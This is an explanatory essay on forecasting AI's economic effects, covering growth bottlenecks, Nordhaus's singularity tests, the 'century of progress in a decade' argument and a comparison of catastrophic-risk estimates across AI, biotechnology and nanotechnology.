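| Share of tasks that improve | Total output if they improve tenfold | Total output if they improve a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |

If a technology affects a tenth of the economy, improving it a thousandfold rather than tenfold adds only about 1% to output. Borrowing the wrong growth rate from another field would therefore hardly change a forecast of its economic impact. The number of tasks the technology can do matters far more.

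Moving workers from the improved tasks to the others would raise these figures. If half of all tasks needed no labor and the workers who had done them moved to the other half, output could quadruple instead of doubling, but it would still have a limit.

The value of σ also matters a great deal. If 10% of tasks improve a thousandfold, output rises by 11% when σ is 0.5, doubles when σ is 1, and rises about 16-fold when σ is 2. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5. Nordhaus reviewed earlier studies in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) and concluded that the elasticity could not be reliably distinguished from 1.

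### What bottlenecks imply for AI

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in a model where AI can take over tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti report that the model allows explosive growth if AI automates both completely, but that bottlenecks may otherwise limit growth.

Jones and Tonetti's history of the American economy suggests that growth depends mainly on machines taking over new tasks. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving at their historical pace. The figure is uncertain because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when. If the estimate is roughly right, forecasts that only extrapolate the performance of existing machines leave out most of what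 drives growth.

In one simulation, AI continues the broad historical pattern of automation, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, and growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy can reach infinite income, but the gap between the two results shows how much a forecast can change when it applies the computer industry's history to the whole economy.

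Critics of these simulations think automation could come much faster. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in the faster scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, whereas the blog's author expects at least 30%. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which runaway growth is possible even though tasks are hard to substitute for one another. In this model, more capital produces more data, which makes capital more productive. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which a singularity can occur despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

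Most of this disagreement is about how soon machines could do the last few tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth cannot accelerate until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. Progress in software or DNA sequencing, however fast, would therefore not be enough on its own.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

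Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was about to transform the economy. He defined an economic singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. In his model, information capital (computers, software and similar assets) improves and can replace labour easily enough that the economy eventually consists almost entirely of machines producing more machines.

He first tested whether consumers were spending more on products with rapidly falling prices. Across 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012, those products tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. This reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, but the effect was in the direction of Baumol's slowdown.

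He then proposed six tests of production. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of them and adds other indicators, with results to 1 July 2026. The three tests it leaves out are hard to measure or could support either conclusion.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result, 2017 | Stanford's assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | ambiguous | not included |
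| Productivity growth rises | negative | neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | positive, but about 100 years away | strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | negative | not included |
| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | positive, but over 100 years away | mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss rapid growth | negative | not included |

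Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The version he published in 2021, summarised in the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, reached the same conclusion with slightly different tests, including whether wage growth was accelerating.

His estimates of 100 years come from extending slow trends in a straight line. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, which would take it to 80% around 2100. But growth in his simulation takes off only after about seventy years. An economy heading for a singularity could therefore fail most of his tests for decades. This makes the tests better at detecting an acceleration that has begun than at ruling out a later one.

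Two of the Stanford lab's twelve indicators show strong evidence of transformation: capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Four show mild evidence and six show none. The lab compares recent values with 2010 levels, so an old upward trend can count as strong evidence just by continuing. Growth in output and productivity, which would have to change in a real transformation, showed no break. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

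Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, is more optimistic about the recent productivity figures. According to Fortune (2026), he estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and thinks businesses are starting to benefit from their investments in AI. The think tank CSIS disagrees, arguing in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the pattern resembles 2009, when firms cut labour faster than output, rather than the late 1990s, when output grew faster. Even if Brynjolfsson is right, growth of 2.7% is far below 20%.

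### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed case for a much faster change in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI will probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. Their argument has five main premises:

1. The amount of research that AI can do is growing far faster than the amount that people can do.
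2. AI will probably match human researchers within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.
3. AI research effort will keep growing rapidly for a decade after that.
4. More research effort speeds up technological progress, despite diminishing returns.
5. Shortages of experiments, equipment and physical labour will not cancel out the gain.

By one estimate, better training makes AI about ten times as efficient each year, while the hardware available to run it grows 2.5-fold. Together these could support 25 times as many copies of a model each year, an increase of 2,400%. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year at most, so the number of AI copies could grow about 600 times as fast.

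People can miss such growth until it is nearly complete. If AI did the equivalent of 0.1% of human research this year and grew 25-fold annually, it would do 2.5% next year and more than 60% the year after. But this counts copies of a model as researchers, which makes sense only if AI can do nearly all of a researcher's job, so the second premise is crucial. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with rapid gains on science and programming tests, but acknowledge that real research involves choosing directions and waiting for results. In METR's later tests, models still did badly at designing useful evaluations.

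In the paper's conservative scenario for the third premise, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (The paper's text at one point gives ten-billion-fold, which does not match its table.) The hardware for running AI would have to grow about a thousandfold over that decade. If computing becomes 32 times cheaper, as under Moore's law, spending must still rise about 32-fold. That is possible if AI earns enough money, but it is not a cautious assumption.

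The fourth premise uses a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The constant α sets the scale, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4.

To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort must first rise about 21-fold. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. The total increase is about 600-fold, far less than the ten-million-fold increase in the conservative scenario.

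The fifth premise is the weakest. The forecast allows for physical limits with a formula in which thinking accounts for 70% of research effort and physical inputs for 30%, and more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. Under this formula, a ten-million-fold increase in thinking raises total research effort almost 80,000-fold, even with no new laboratories. But if thinking is a poor substitute for physical inputs, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, unlimited thinking can raise research effort only 3.3-fold. The 600-fold requirement lies between these two results, so the conclusion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which nobody has measured for AI.

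MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge a similar problem in a footnote crediting the economist Philip Trammell. If additional researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that can't run in parallel, ten million times as much research effort speeds up progress about 13-fold. They admit that this is so close to the required tenfold speedup that the case is no longer clear, especially once ideas also get harder to find.

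There are good reasons to expect more than a 3.3-fold gain. AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Because experiments would be valuable, people would also have an incentive to build more laboratories and eventually automate them. But new laboratories take time to build, and the argument requires the gain to come within a decade.

They also reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century of progress could occur even if medicine did not advance. That may be true of knowledge, but a century of progress in mathematics within a decade would not transform the economy the way a century of progress in medicine, energy and manufacturing would. They themselves note that economic productivity does not simply follow the average rate of progress.

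### Different limits in different fields

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would speed up progress most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in fields where experiments are slow or expensive.

Software has fewer physical limits than other technologies. A program can often be tested in seconds and copied at almost no cost, although experiments on large AI models need scarce computing power. If AI improved every technology as fast as it might improve software, the case for expecting a century of technological progress in a decade would be strong.

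Researchers in biology have to wait for living things to grow or respond to treatment. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, seven of them in human trials and review. Even if AI eliminated the other five years, development would be only 1.7 times as fast. Companies could test more drugs at once, but they would need more patients and would still wait years for results they could use to design the next drug.

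MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to work out the protein structures that the AI program AlphaFold predicted in one year. But finding a protein's structure is only an early step in developing a drug, so the time from idea to patient did not fall 80-fold.

In nanotechnology, simulations could suggest reactions for building molecular machines, but researchers would still have to try them with real instruments. Researchers have only recently begun to build structures by placing carbon atoms where they want them, so there is little data on how well simulations predict which reactions will work.

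Materials could also limit rapid industrial growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that build more factories, doubling their number about every 2.5 years. They calculate that enough solar power for a hundredfold increase in energy use would require about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the amount in known and expected deposits. They note that ordinary rock contains far more. But extracting it would require better mining technology, so the expansion would depend on progress in a field that gets less attention.

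Regulation differs between fields too. Drug companies need approval before they can sell a medicine, while developers can release most software without it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) lists regulation among the reasons AI might not lead to explosive growth, which it defines as more than 30% a year. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, includes some bottlenecks but not rules against automating particular occupations, so its forecasts may be too fast for heavily regulated work.

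MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that only a few countries would have to allow rapid growth, because the rest would fall behind. This argument is more convincing for factories than for medicine, because looser rules would not make patients respond to a drug any faster.

### How grouped forecasts have turned out

Ray Kurzweil's predictions are the best-known test of forecasting from a general law of acceleration. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and their verdicts split roughly evenly between true and false. When Armstrong repeated this with the book's predictions for 2019, the volunteers rated more than half of them outright false.

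The gradings don't directly test Kurzweil's growth rates, because many of his predictions are about what people would do with computers. For example, he expected people to dictate most text by 2009. Speech recognition improved greatly, but most people kept typing. So his record is better evidence about the gap between performance and adoption than about whether computers improved exponentially.

Much older forecasts have failed in a similar way. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on the growth of coal extraction. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams believed coal output doubled about every ten years. Twelve such doublings after 1900 would have multiplied it by 4,096, but it grew roughly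 tenfold.

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are often about how history works rather than about the technology. Those who expect a transformation tend to assume that technological change has one long-run direction and pace. The historian David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology pay too much attention to inventions and too little to what people use, which includes many old technologies. A single rate of progress based on the newest inventions would leave out most of those older technologies.

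Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, estimates how long other civilisations would produce signals that we could detect, assuming that a civilisation's technology as a whole improves exponentially at a single rate. That rate determines the estimate, which is about 2,000 years if technology doubles every century, 100 years if it doubles every five years, and less than 20 years if it doubles in well under a year. Garrett acknowledges that individual technologies follow S-curves and calls his formula a first approximation. But technology as a whole has no unit, so nobody can measure which doubling time is right.

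### How estimates of risk diverged

Risk estimates for biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI have also diverged. In the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, people at an Oxford conference estimated how likely various disasters were to cause human extinction by 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord gave estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), and the Forecasting Research Institute later ran a tournament in which experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") estimated some of the same risks.

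| Estimate | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 (median) | 5% | 2% | 5% for weapons, 0.5% for accidents |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | about 3% | no separate figure |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (median) | 3% | 1% | no headline figure |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.4% | 0.01% | no headline figure |

The rows are not directly comparable. Ord's estimates are for the next hundred years and include disasters that permanently destroy humanity's potential without killing everyone, while the others are for extinction by 2100. The 2008 survey was also informal, and the people who attended a conference on catastrophes may have been unusually worried about them.

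Still, nanotechnology's place in the ranking changed a great deal. The people surveyed in 2008 thought nanotechnology weapons were as dangerous as AI. Ord gave a combined 2% to all the human-made risks he did not list separately, so any share for nanotechnology was at most a fifth of his estimate for AI. In the meantime, AI had improved rapidly, while nobody had built a molecular factory. A forecaster who had grouped the two because both were exponential technologies would have missed that change.

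Risk may also grow at a different rate from economic benefit. Jones points out that weak links can delay the benefits of AI while making its dangers arrive sooner. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to get past nearly every bottleneck, but someone who wants to cause harm may need to break only one link, such as the computer security of a bank or a virology laboratory.
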